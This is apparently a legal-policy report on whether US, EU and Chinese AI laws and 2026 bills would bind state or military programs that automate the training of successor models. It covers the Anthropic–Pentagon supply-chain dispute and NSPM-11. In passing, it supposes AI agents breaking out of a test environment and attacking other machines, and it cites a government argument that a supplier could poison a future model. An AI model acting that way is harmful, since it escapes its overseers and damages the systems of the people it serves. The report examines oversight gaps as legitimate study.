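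A state has more power over contractors on their own premises, provided it treats them like everyone else. In *United States v. Washington* (2022), the Supreme Court unanimously struck down a Washington State law that made it easier for federal contractors' workers at Hanford, a former nuclear weapons site, to claim compensation for illness. The Court held that the law singled out the federal government's contractors and so put costs on the government that others did not bear. SB 53, by contrast, applies to frontier developers whether or not they have federal customers, so winning a Pentagon contract does not release a company from reporting on its other research.

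States would have more difficulty requiring federal contractors to hold a license. In *Leslie Miller, Inc. v. Arkansas* (1956), the Supreme Court sided with a builder that Arkansas had fined for working on an Air Force base without a state license. The Court reasoned that the requirement would let the state second-guess the Air Force's choice of contractor. A state that required a license for frontier training would probably lose a similar case if a federal agency had already chosen the company. States can therefore monitor some of what contractors do, but they have little power to keep research out of a federal program.

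### The federal drafts aimed at companies

Congress can regulate federal agencies without anyone's consent, but most of its AI proposals concern companies. The most detailed is the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would require frontier AI companies to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents and let licensed outside auditors examine their precautions.

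Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, reviews these provisions in detail and mentions no exemption for defense or intelligence agencies. The draft may not need one, because its duties fall on companies and would not apply to an agency that trained its own model.

The draft would also make displacement less likely, because it would leave companies freer than some states might want. For three years, it would block state laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models. It defines development to include choosing training objectives, training a model, and deciding whether it is safe enough to deploy, which are roughly the tasks that machines would take over in automated successor training. Bullock expects courts to read the block as covering more than the existing state safety laws the draft would replace. He also finds it unclear whether a company would have to do anything if an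 auditor found its precautions inadequate. A company in that position would have little reason to join a security program to avoid regulation.

The draft's whistleblower section would do little for a contractor's employees. Bullock points out that it protects only people who report a violation of federal law, although legal AI development could also endanger the public. Research for a security agency would often be legal even if it endangered the public.

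The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act has a similar focus. Representative Whitesides's office says the bill's requests for internal figures would be part of testing agreements between government and industry. These agreements would not cover an agency's own research, so the bill could leave the government well informed about companies' automated research without improving what it knows about its own.

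Two other bills treat national security differently. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a draft from Representative Lieu's office, would have a cabinet secretary decide which entities to cover, partly by considering the need to include those whose work could advance AI capabilities in national security. Military relevance is therefore a reason to cover an organization, though the bill seems more likely to cover defense contractors than the agencies they serve.

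The AI Guardrails Act would explicitly apply to the Department of Defense. It would forbid the department three uses of AI, including launching nuclear weapons and domestic mass surveillance, according to the *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026) from Senator Slotkin's office. But the bill restricts uses, so the department could still train a successor model as long as it didn't use that model for the forbidden tasks.

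### When "person" includes the government

When a federal law does not name the government, whether it applies to government agencies depends largely on the word "person". The general definition for federal statutes covers individuals, companies, partnerships and similar bodies, but does not mention government agencies. Courts also presume that "person" does not include the government.

The Supreme Court applied this presumption in *Vermont Agency of Natural Resources v. United States ex rel. Stevens* (2000). A former employee had sued the agency under the False Claims Act, accusing it of overstating the hours its staff spent on federally funded projects. The act penalizes "any person" who makes a false claim for federal money. The Court held that a state agency was not a person under the act, and said it would set the presumption aside only if there was evidence that Congress intended otherwise.

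In *Return Mail, Inc. v. United States Postal Service* (2019), the Supreme Court extended the same reasoning to a federal agency. The Postal Service wanted to challenge a company's patent through a procedure open to "a person who is not the owner". The Court ruled six to three that it could not. Other parts of patent law sometimes used "person" to include the government, but the Court found this usage too inconsistent to overcome the presumption that the word excludes it.

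An older case, *Nardone v. United States* (1937), went the other way. The Communications Act of 1934 provided that "no person" could intercept a message and reveal its contents without the sender's permission. Federal agents tapped the phones of some alcohol smugglers, and prosecutors argued that the ban did not cover government agents. The Supreme Court held that it did, because a law meant to prevent a wrong can cover officials who commit that wrong. It said the presumption that general laws exclude the government serves mainly to protect the government's established rights and to prevent absurd results, such as applying a speed limit to a police officer chasing a criminal.

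A ban on superintelligence is closer to the wiretap law than to patent procedure, because it is meant to prevent a disaster that would be just as bad if a government laboratory caused it. But *Stevens* and *Return Mail* are more recent, and a court that doubted its competence in military matters would find it easier to follow them.

A favorable ruling might not end the matter, as events after *Nardone* show. In May 1940, President Franklin Roosevelt told his attorney general in a confidential memorandum that he was convinced the Court had not meant the decision to apply to grave matters of national defense, and he authorized wiretaps on suspected spies. The executive branch thus continued the forbidden wiretapping under its own secret reading of the law.

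### The Sanders–Casar ban

According to Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, "no person or entity" could develop or deploy superintelligence. The word "entity" supports applying the ban to the Pentagon, because it often refers to public bodies and the presumption that "person" excludes the government does not automatically extend to it. The bill's purpose also supports this reading. Its new AI department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, and neither that task nor the worldwide ban the sponsors want makes much sense if the US government may build one.

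The rest of the scheme seems designed for businesses. Its "corporate death penalty" could not apply to the National Security Agency. Stan (2026) writes in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the charters that would follow the pause are for companies. Roll Call reports that "firms" would have to submit plans before development. Senator Sanders's office presented the ban as a way to hold "frontier labs" to their promises, citing earlier commitments by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause if their technology became too dangerous. A court would find few signs in this material that Congress meant to restrain the military.

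A definition in the bill could override all these inferences. Sanders's office has published the full text, but neither the sponsors' summary nor the accounts by Stan and Roll Call mention a definition that includes or excludes federal agencies. Based on the summary's wording alone, the argument that the ban would not bind an agency is the stronger one, but it is not overwhelming.

An agency's employees would be more exposed than the agency itself. A government scientist, as an individual, counts as a person under the bill, so she could face its prison terms. But the Justice Department would have to bring the case, and it belongs to the same executive branch that gave her the work. A contractor's staff might worry more, since a later administration could decide that the agency had no authority to approve the project.

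### Khanna's bill

Khanna released only a summary when he announced the Human Control Over AI Act, so outsiders could not determine its scope. According to *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026), the bill's new licensing agency would focus on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. It would also regulate the advanced chips that the laboratories use. All four developers are companies, and the summary does not mention military or intelligence research.

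A ban on a kind of model could in principle apply to anyone who builds it, including a security agency. But the ban would no longer apply once the new regulator approved the activity, so the agency could lawfully continue if it got permission. The president could press the regulator to agree. Much would depend on how independent the regulator was and whether it had staff with the clearances to judge a secret project.

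One provision of the bill would make it a crime against humanity to deploy an AI model that destroys civilian populations. It fits governments better than companies, since states and their armies have committed most crimes of that kind. But it would punish an attack without prohibiting the training of the model used in it.

Khanna has said he based the bill on discussions with AI safety nonprofits, including METR and MIRI. MIRI researchers drafted the treaty that would bind governments directly, so the bill's final text might cover federal agencies even though the summary does not mention them.

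### How Congress could bind its own agencies

The doubt about both bills comes from their drafting, and Congress has removed similar doubts before. The Atomic Energy Act defines "person" to include every government agency except the Atomic Energy Commission, which made the country's nuclear weapons at the time. The sponsors of the superintelligence ban compare its prison terms with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. If the sponsors also borrowed the Act's definition of "person", the ban would cover every government agency that Congress didn't explicitly exempt.

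The amended Clean Air Act requires federal facilities to comply, but it lets the president exempt a particular source of pollution if the "paramount interest of the United States" requires it. Each exemption lasts at most a year unless the president renews it, and the president must report it to Congress. An AI law with such a clause would still let a determined president continue successor training, but only through a decision that Congress could see and challenge. That would help distinguish research that the law had pushed into an agency from research the agency was already doing.

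Congress could also forbid agencies to spend money on automated AI research. Because a spending ban withdraws the funds directly, it would apply whether or not an agency counts as a "person" or "entity" under the law. The ban would need careful wording, because an agency could otherwise describe the training of successor models as ordinary software development and pay for it from another budget.

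Dean Ball's prediction that a ban would need some exemption for the state is therefore a prediction about politics. American law makes it easy to leave the government out by accident, but it doesn't require Congress to do so. For an agency that trains a successor on its own computers and never sells it, the existing laws and the 2026 proposals come out as follows:

| Law or proposal | What leaves security work out | Effect on a state successor-training project |
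|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Article 2(3) on defense and national security; Articles 2(6) and 2(8) on research; model rules begin with commercial supply | Free; some doubt about a model bought from a contractor |
| Council of Europe convention | Defense is outside its scope; national security is optional; it excludes most research | Free |
| California SB 53 | Covers a "person"; excludes risks from lawful federal activity; yields to conflicting federal contracts | Free; a contractor still reports on its other research |
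| New York RAISE Act | Same definitions as California; needs a link to New York; exempts academic research at universities | Free |
| Illinois SB 315 | Transparency rules like California's; federal immunity from state law | Free, including from the audits |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | No security exemption in Bullock's account; duties fall on companies | Probably not covered |
| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act | Evaluators request data from industry | Probably not covered |
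| Sanders–Casar ban | No stated exemption; "person or entity" leaves the government's position open | Uncertain; probably free unless the bill's definitions name agencies |
| Khanna's bill | Only a summary released at its announcement; regulator focuses on four companies | Unknown; the regulator could approve the project even if the ban applied |

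## What China's AI rules leave outside their scope

Most of China's binding AI rules apply to services offered to the public, so they don't cover army laboratories or companies that train models only for their own staff. Like the American and European laws, they therefore give little reason to move automated research into state programs. The main exception is a set of ethics-review rules from April 2026, which cover research itself.

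### Rules for public services

In July 2023, the Cyberspace Administration of China (the country's internet regulator) and six other agencies issued the Interim Measures for generative AI. The measures regulate services such as ChatGPT that are offered to the mainland public, according to Library of Congress' *China* (2023). Article 2, translated in ETO AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, exempts companies, universities, research institutions and other bodies that "research, develop, and use generative AI technology" without offering it to the mainland public.

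This exemption depends on who uses the model, regardless of how capable it is. A company could train a very large model, have it design the next one and repeat the process several times without being subject to the measures, as long as the public had no access to the models.

If the company later released one of these models, the measures would also affect how it had trained that model. Articles 7 and 8, in the text on CYRILLA, require providers to improve the quality of their training data and write clear rules for labeling it. A company planning a public release therefore has to consider these duties during training, unlike an army that keeps its models secret.

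China's older rules also apply to companies that use algorithms in internet information services. The 2022 provisions cover recommendation algorithms, and the 2023 provisions cover "deep synthesis", meaning AI-generated or altered text, images and sound. If a service can influence public opinion, its provider must file details of the algorithm with the regulator and assess its security. The labeling measures, in force since September 2025, require internet information services to mark AI-generated content. None of these duties apply to a model that only writes training code inside a company.

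### Networks, data and the Central Military Commission

The Cybersecurity Law covers more of companies' internal operations, but it protects their networks and does not restrict their research. Its new Article 20, in force since January 2026, commits the state to support AI research, training data and computing power, and to strengthen ethical norms, risk monitoring and supervision. In CSET's translation, *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), the article imposes no duties on developers.

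Other articles of the law do impose duties on anyone who owns or manages a network. An AI company must protect its computing cluster against intrusion, keep network logs for at least six months and report security incidents. The company might have to report that its AI agents broke out of a test environment and attacked other machines, but it would not have to report that they had trained a better model.

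Article 79 of the Cybersecurity Law leaves the security of military networks to the Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces. Article 54 of the 2021 Data Security Law does the same for military data. DigiChina's *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021) translates Article 54 as telling the commission to act "according to provisions separate from this Law". The Chinese text printed below the translation gives the military less freedom, because the commission writes its own rules but must base them on this law (依据本法). Under either reading, the article gives civilian regulators no part in writing or enforcing those rules.

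These clauses mention networks and data but not AI models. The generative AI rules apply only to services offered to the public, so they don't need a military clause to exclude an army laboratory.

China's civilian intelligence service has no similar exemption. The Data Security Law requires government bodies to protect their data and sets penalties for officials responsible for failures. But it also makes the "national security authorities" regulators within their own field, so the Ministry of State Security would probably supervise itself.

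### Ethics review of the research itself

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other bodies issued the new ethics-review measures for AI in early April 2026. According to the full translation in Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*, the measures cover research and development in China that may pose ethical risks to human dignity, public order, life and health, the environment or sustainable development, whether or not the public will ever use the result.

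Companies and universities that do such work must set up an ethics committee. Those without a committee, or whose committee can't do the review, must hire an outside review center. The project's leader submits the research plan, the sources of funding and data, an explanation of the algorithms, an assessment of ethical risks and an emergency plan. The committee normally has 30 days to approve the project, require changes or reject it. It must check an approved project about once a year or more often, and can suspend or end it if the risks change.

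One criterion comes close to a rule on loss of control. Reviewers must consider whether users can "control, guide, and intervene in the basic operation" of the system, and whether the developers have plans for monitoring and emergencies. A strict committee could reject the training of a successor model on this ground if no person could follow what the AI agents were doing. But the measures do not mention AI systems that train other AI systems, or limit how much of the research they may do.

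The reviewers' independence is also limited. Under the 2023 general ethics rules, translated in CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2025), a committee needs at least seven members, including some from other organizations. But the company sets up and funds the committee, and the project's leader is the first to decide whether the work is risky enough to need a review.

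For a short list of activities, a panel of experts organized by the government must examine the committee's decision as well:

- systems that combine humans and machines and strongly affect behavior, emotions or health;
- models and applications that can influence public opinion or mobilize society;
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings that involve risks to safety or health.

An AI agent that runs experiments is highly autonomous, but a computing cluster is not obviously a dangerous setting unless one already believes that the successor model could be dangerous. A large language model fits the entry on public opinion more easily, so the government's experts might examine a successor's training because the new model could write propaganda, and pay little attention to how the company made it.

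The 2023 rules already contained all three entries in almost the same words, so the new measures added nothing on self-improving AI. But the industry and science ministries may change the list as needed. If they added the automated training of successor systems, every civilian project of that kind would have to go before a government panel, and this would not require a new law. China could therefore introduce something like a licensing system more quickly than the US Congress could.

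It is still hard to judge how strictly committees apply the measures. In May 2026, the industry ministry began a pilot program to write more than five standards and build a database of risk cases, according to SESEC's *MIIT Launched Pilot Program for AI Ethics Review*.

### A successor model, with and without the army

Suppose a private Chinese company has AI agents choose the training data for a new model, write the code and run the tests. Only the company's own engineers will use the model. A year later, the army hires the company to continue the project in secret. The duties at each stage would be roughly as follows:

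| Rules | Company working alone | Under a military research contract |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI, algorithm, deep-synthesis and labeling rules | No filing, security assessment or labels, since there is no public service | The same |
| Cybersecurity Law | Protect the network, keep logs, report incidents | The same on the company's network, plus secrecy law if it holds state secrets; the Central Military Commission's rules on military networks |
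| Data Security Law | Regular risk assessments, sent to the authorities, if the company handles "important data" | The commission's rules for military data; secrecy law for state secrets |
| Ethics review | Committee review if the project may pose ethical risks; expert panel if it is on the list | No stated exemption, but no clear body to organize the expert panel |

While the company works alone, its internal model can face stricter ethics rules than a public one. A project on the list may skip the expert panel if it already needs a filing or permit that includes ethical requirements. A public chatbot may qualify, but the internal model needs no filing, so the company would have to apply to the provincial authorities for a panel.

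The military contract does not clearly end the ethics review. The 2023 rules contain no military exemption, only a requirement that people handle matters of national security and state secrets properly and lawfully. The Central Military Commission's science and technology committee was one of the ten bodies that issued the rules, which suggests that the army accepted ethics review in principle.

The procedure is poorly suited to military work, however. Provincial authorities or ministries under the State Council, China's cabinet, organize the expert panels, and the Central Military Commission is neither. After approval, the company would have 30 days to register a listed project, including its research plan, on the science ministry's national platform. Secrecy law would presumably keep a classified plan off that platform. People with security clearances inside the company or the army would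 probably review the project instead, with no civilian official able to check their review.

The contract thus makes the project harder to see, but it does not allow the company to do anything previously forbidden. That would change if the ministries added successor training to the list and their experts began rejecting projects. A company might then look for a military sponsor to avoid a civilian panel, which would be displacement in the sense used here.

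### The missing general law

A general AI law could settle some of these questions, but China does not have one yet. In March 2026, the legislature's standing committee planned only "further research" on AI legislation, according to China Daily's *Emerging sectors in legislative focus* (2026). MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026) reports that by May, the State Council's agenda for the year included speeding up work on a comprehensive law. On July 31 and again on November 3, the national planning agency promised to speed up the law, according to IT之家's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026) and Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026).

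At the November press conference, a planning official also promised safety standards and ethical guidelines for the whole life cycle of AI. These could cover training as well as finished services, but he did not mention automated research or military work.

Chinese scholars have written their own drafts of a general AI law. DigiChina's *Forum* (2023) discusses an early expert proposal, and a version from Zhejiang University appeared in October 2026. These drafts do not bind the legislature, and the existing laws on networks and data are a better guide to how it will treat the army. Both laws assign military matters to the Central Military Commission in a single sentence near the end. A general AI law that copied this sentence would let the army decide whether its own laboratories could automate AI research.

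### How close Chinese AI companies are to the army

The Cairo Review argues that there is no evidence that Chinese AI laboratories are deeply involved in the country's military industry. It contrasts them with American companies, whose models the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies already use. If this is right, a Chinese military program could not simply expand an existing partnership with a frontier developer.

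In *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy of Georgetown University studied 343 Chinese military contracts for AI equipment from 2020. Most of the suppliers were private technology companies founded after 2010, not the big state-owned arms makers, so the army evidently knows how to buy AI from private firms.

The two findings are compatible, because a company that sells drones or image-recognition software to the army may be unable to train a frontier model. The contracts also date from before ChatGPT, so they are not evidence of what today's leading laboratories do. A classified research contract in China would leave little public evidence, so the lack of evidence behind the Cairo Review's judgment counts for less than it would for an ordinary commercial deal. The army could also use Chinese models without any contract, since several leading developers let anyone download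 their weights. That would give it a capable model to start from, but not the researchers who know how to build the next one.

### Steering without ownership

Beijing may be able to influence a company's research without a military contract or a takeover. Officials can use party channels, security reviews, model registration, government purchasing and access to computing power to push private companies in the direction they want, an approach the Cairo Review calls "state steering". State-owned enterprises are building large computing platforms, and the current five-year plan calls for model evaluation and for national monitoring and dispatch of computing resources. A company that depends on state computing power has a strong reason to listen to the officials who allocate it.

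Chinese law also requires network operators to provide technical support when police or national security agencies lawfully protect national security or investigate crimes. Under the Data Security Law, a company that refuses to hand over data to these agencies can be fined 50,000 to 500,000 yuan, or roughly $7,000 to $74,000. These duties would help an agency obtain a company's data, but it is much less clear that they would let the agency order the company to train a new model.

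Formal ownership would add little to these powers and might considerably weaken China's leading developers, which rely on elite engineers, commercial customers, open research networks and the freedom to try new designs. The Cairo Review warns that a nationalized laboratory could lose its best researchers and fall behind, even with privileged access to state computing power. Supporters of the soft nationalization thesis expect Washington to make a similar calculation, but Beijing starts with more control and so has less to gain from buying a developer.

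The article lists five conditions under which Beijing might go further:

- a company becomes indispensable but resists official guidance;
- a model causes a serious safety or political incident;
- war or an acute crisis breaks out, for example over Taiwan;
- the United States crosses a dangerous capability threshold while China still depends on private firms whose interests differ from the state's;
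- companies move their computing abroad or otherwise out of the state's control.

Even then, it expects Beijing to begin with stricter licensing, compulsory access to models, control over computing power and direct instructions. The condition about the United States matters most for the displacement argument. An American limit that slowed research would make that condition less likely to arise. If the limit instead pushed the work into a secret American program, Chinese officials might conclude that the threshold was near and tighten control over their own companies.

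Steering also makes displacement in China hard to detect. If Beijing restricted automated successor training and then quietly told one favored company to continue, the researchers, the computers and the owner could all stay the same. That would still be displacement if the instruction came from a security agency, but an outside observer looking for a new military laboratory would not find one.

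## Whether defense contracts could carry research that companies may not do

If a ban on automated successor training left a company's researchers and chips idle, a security agency could contract with the company to use them. This would cost the agency much less than building a state laboratory to do the research. In the earlier example, the agency would have had to spend 85 on a capability worth 100, a gain of 15, so it did better to keep the last legal commercial model, which gave it a gain of 20. If an idle company could supply the same capability for 50, the agency would gain 50 and the research would go ahead.

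The agency would need a company willing to do the research, or a way to compel one. The company would want some assurance that it was not committing a crime. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows how much a company's unwillingness matters.

### The two uses that Anthropic refused

American defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon has had special versions, called Claude Gov, since March 2025. Anthropic's terms for this work allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls these terms "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic could not enforce them by technical means or see how the Pentagon used the model. The Pentagon still gave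 the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

That fall, while the two sides discussed putting Claude on a new Pentagon platform, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow it "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that lawmakers had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

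Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and gave him three days to accept. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would label it a supply-chain risk and shut it out of government work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. He was threatening to treat the company either as a danger to national security or as essential to it.

Amodei refused. On February 27, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. The formal designation followed on March 3. The next day Emil Michael, the under secretary whose memo had called Anthropic hostile, emailed Amodei about a new contract and told him "we are very close here".

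### Two laws and two courts

The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, used two laws against Anthropic, and the courts have so far disagreed about the results. The narrower law lets the department exclude a supplier if an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert a national security system. Judge Rita Lin provisionally blocked Anthropic's designation as a risk under that law in March and ruled against it on August 27. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, had given it no chance to respond beforehand and had no adequate basis for calling it a risk.

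The government's main argument changed during the case. Michael first warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off during a military operation. But Anthropic cannot reach a model once it is running on Pentagon systems, so the government's lawyers argued instead that the company might poison a future version. Lin granted a permanent injunction but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier and lawfully end its contracts with Anthropic.

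The broader law, from 2018, covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product to deny its function. On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's use of it against Anthropic by two votes to one. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority thought the company's motives were irrelevant. It reasoned that Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon cannot rely on old versions that "remain trapped in amber". The majority also held that the Pentagon had excluded the company for rejecting a contract term rather than for its views on regulation. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law covered deceptive sabotage, not a supplier's honest enforcement of its terms.

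On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would agree to a rehearing. In California, the government had already appealed Lin's March injunction, and Axios, in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), expected it to appeal the August ruling too.

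For now the second designation stands, and the Pentagon has been replacing Claude. It had moved 90 percent of its classified AI work off Anthropic by September 10, according to *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026). It planned to move the rest by October, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). But the National Security Agency, which is part of the same department, was deploying Anthropic's Mythos model in the spring, according to news reports that Lin cites.

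### What a refusal is worth

Anthropic could withhold its own agreement but could not keep AI out of the uses it opposed. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*. Hegseth had told Amodei that other suppliers never raised such concerns. The Pentagon therefore lost some months of work and one of its best models when Anthropic refused. A refusal would matter more if every frontier developer joined it or if only one company could do the work.

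Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute argues that a supplier whose product is embedded in military systems cannot expect to keep "a private veto over lawful operations". Henderson worried that the next supplier would have to accept the secretary's terms or risk also being designated a supply-chain risk. Both points would apply to a company that declined to do secret AI research, although a court might find it harder to call a company a supply-chain risk over a product it had never agreed to make.

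The "any lawful use" clause would permit the Pentagon to use Claude to design and train a successor only if a ban on such research did not apply to the Pentagon. Anthropic's two restrictions would not have prevented this use, since neither concerns AI research.

The appeals court's reasoning also gives the Pentagon a motive to supervise training itself. If a supplier is risky because it shapes every new version of its model, the department would be safer with a model whose training it controls. The Pentagon would have this motive even if companies faced no limits, so any resulting research would count as part of *s*, the state work that would happen anyway.

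### What NSPM-11 tells agencies to do

On June 5, 2026, Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), which covers AI for the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other bodies with a national security role. It replaces a Biden-era memorandum and deals with several of the issues in the Anthropic dispute.

Agencies must ensure that no company has the ability to disable or degrade an AI system the armed forces depend on, or to change it materially without the government's knowledge and approval. Contract clauses are one way to do this, but the requirement covers a company's abilities as well as its promises. The rule requires a human decision at delivery but not during training, so a company could still train a new model by any method, including an automated one, and the government would then approve or reject the result.

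The memorandum also orders agencies to end contracts and subcontracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" contrary to its policies. An agency head may make exceptions of up to a year for testing, urgent operations and other critical work, but must report each one to two White House advisers within 30 days. One refusal to join a research project would hardly be a repeated pattern, but a company whose standard terms always ruled out such projects would be at greater risk of losing its contracts.

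Agencies are to prefer commercial or open-source AI. They may customize it, or develop their own, where a commercial product is unsuitable "due to security or mission limitations". This exception is now a fallback, but after a ban an agency could cite it to justify building a replacement for commercial models.

Plans for the computing this work needs are less far along. The memorandum asked for a roadmap that should include high-security facilities for "next-generation AI systems operating at scale" and a range for testing AI. The roadmap would only plan these facilities, and Congress would have to fund them. The quoted phrase fits running models better than training them, though a large cluster can do both.

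The Department of Energy has a separate role through the Genesis Mission, which Trump created by executive order in November 2025. It is meant to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data, train scientific models on them and use AI agents to automate research. NSPM-11 directs the department to use Genesis to develop national security applications of AI, with private partners where useful. The department's nuclear weapons laboratories already combine secret work, large computers and contractors whom federal immunity protects from state law. But Genesis aims to automate research in fields such as nuclear energy and biotechnology, so someone would have to redirect its agents before they worked on better general-purpose models.

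The presidential memorandum has a classified annex covering "sensitive national security issues", and outsiders cannot know whether it mentions automated AI research. The annex cannot lawfully authorize anything that Congress has forbidden, because a presidential memorandum ranks below a statute and this one includes a commitment to follow applicable law. The annex could still contain a secret interpretation of a ban, as Roosevelt's wiretapping memorandum did.

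The published text sets one standard that bears on loss of control. AI systems that agencies adopt must be controllable, meaning that people can monitor them and correct them when necessary, and agencies must prioritize research on this. The privacy group EPIC, in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), says that the memorandum "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and civil liberties. The control standard is similarly weak here, because it applies to systems that agencies adopt and hardly addresses experiments on systems they have not yet adopted.

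The annex and the computing roadmap were due by September 3, and new purchasing procedures by October 3. It is unclear whether agencies met these deadlines. The Pentagon sent its buyers guidance on AI contracts in October, but *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) connects it to Trump's separate directives on "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality".

### What a contract can excuse

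If Congress made automated successor training a crime for companies, a defense contract would not by itself make it legal. Three legal tools each give a company less protection from such a law than they appear to.

Other transaction agreements let the Pentagon pay for research and prototypes outside most of its purchasing rules. If a prototype succeeds, the department can often move to production with the same company without a new competition. The Pentagon described OpenAI's $200 million award in 2025 as one of these agreements. They make secret research quicker to arrange by exempting a company from rules such as those on accounting and patents, but they do not exempt it from laws about the research itself.

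The Defense Production Act lets the government place compulsory priority orders, which a company must fill before those of its other customers. Commerce Department regulations let a company refuse if the buyer will not meet the company's regular terms of sale, if the company does not perform the service, or if the company makes the item only for its own use and has never filled an order for it. Anthropic could have argued in February that its two restrictions were terms of sale, although the government might have replied that this phrase means prices and delivery. A company ordered to automate the training of a successor model could argue that it does this only for itself, but that argument would be much weaker once it had sold the service to one agency.

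The act also protects anyone who complies with such an order from liability for resulting "damages or penalties". Of the three tools, this clause comes closest to excusing a company that does banned research. Companies have mostly used it as a defense against customers whose deliveries came late. In *Hercules v. United States* (1996), manufacturers of the herbicide Agent Orange sought repayment from the government for the cost of settling veterans' lawsuits, but the Supreme Court held that the clause gives immunity, not a right to repayment. A company might argue that "penalties" includes criminal ones. A prosecutor would reply that a president cannot use a general law from 1950 to order what Congress later made a specific crime. The prosecutor's argument is better, but Congress could remove the doubt by making the ban apply despite the Defense Production Act.

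The government contractor defense comes from *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), in which a Marine pilot drowned because his helicopter's escape hatch opened outward and would not move under water. The Supreme Court decided that the manufacturer would not be liable for the design under state law if the government had approved reasonably precise specifications, the helicopter matched them, and the manufacturer had warned of any dangers it knew about and the government did not.

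The government contractor defense applies to civil claims but not to prosecution. In automated successor training, it also weakens as AI does more of the research. When AI agents choose the design as they go, the government cannot approve precise specifications beforehand, and the company may not know which dangers to warn about.

The executive branch has other ways to protect a cooperative company. Prosecutors can decline to bring a case, but the usual time limit for federal prosecutions is five years, so a later administration could still bring charges. A president can pardon past crimes, but not future ones. Congress can also protect a company afterward. Telephone companies helped the National Security Agency with warrantless surveillance after the September 11 attacks. The government's request did not keep customers from suing them, but in 2008 Congress passed a law that shielded the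 companies from those suits.

### A company on a classified cluster

Suppose Congress has banned automated successor training, and an agency hires a frontier developer to do it anyway. The company's cleared engineers bring its last legal model to a secret government cluster. Its AI agents design a successor, write the code, run the experiments and train the new model. The agency pays for everything and keeps the finished model. Whether anyone has broken the law depends on how Congress worded the ban:

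| Wording of the ban | Company under contract | Agency using its own staff | Results in commercial models |
|---|---|---|---|
| No developer may do it for commercial release | Allowed | Allowed | Probably allowed if release was not the original purpose |
| No person may release a model that AI systems trained | Allowed | Allowed | Not the model, but its methods |
| No person may do it | Forbidden | Probably allowed | Allowed if the agency shares its results |
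| No person may do it, except in lawful federal activity | Probably allowed | Allowed | Allowed if the agency shares its results |
| No person, including an agency or its contractors, may do, fund or direct it | Forbidden | Forbidden | No lawful results to share |
| No federal money may pay for it | Forbidden if the agency pays | Forbidden | Unaffected for private work |

The third wording is close to the Sanders–Casar ban and would stop this contract. A company is still a "person" when it works for the government, even if courts read the word as excluding the government itself. The agency might then hire the engineers as temporary employees, although they could still be prosecuted as individuals.

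In a more careful arrangement, the company could license its old model to the agency, rent it computers and repair its software, while government staff instructed the AI agents. A person who helps with a crime is normally guilty only if somebody has committed one. If the ban did not cover the agency, and its staff could rely on that, there would be no crime for the company to assist. A law meant to stop companies from contributing to this research through defense contracts would therefore have to forbid supplying and assisting the work as well as doing it.

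The exception for lawful federal activity in the fourth row resembles language in California's and New York's definitions of catastrophic risk. In a federal ban, the exception is partly circular, because an activity is lawful only if no law forbids it, including the ban itself. A court would probably resolve this by letting the agency and its contractor proceed.

Ownership might not stop the company from using the results in its commercial models. Under standard defense rules, a contractor usually keeps title to its inventions and software and gives the government a license, while other transaction agreements leave much of this to negotiation. Secrecy would be a stronger barrier, because the company could not lawfully copy a classified model to its ordinary servers. But the agency could declassify a training method, and would have a reason to if it wanted better products from its suppliers.

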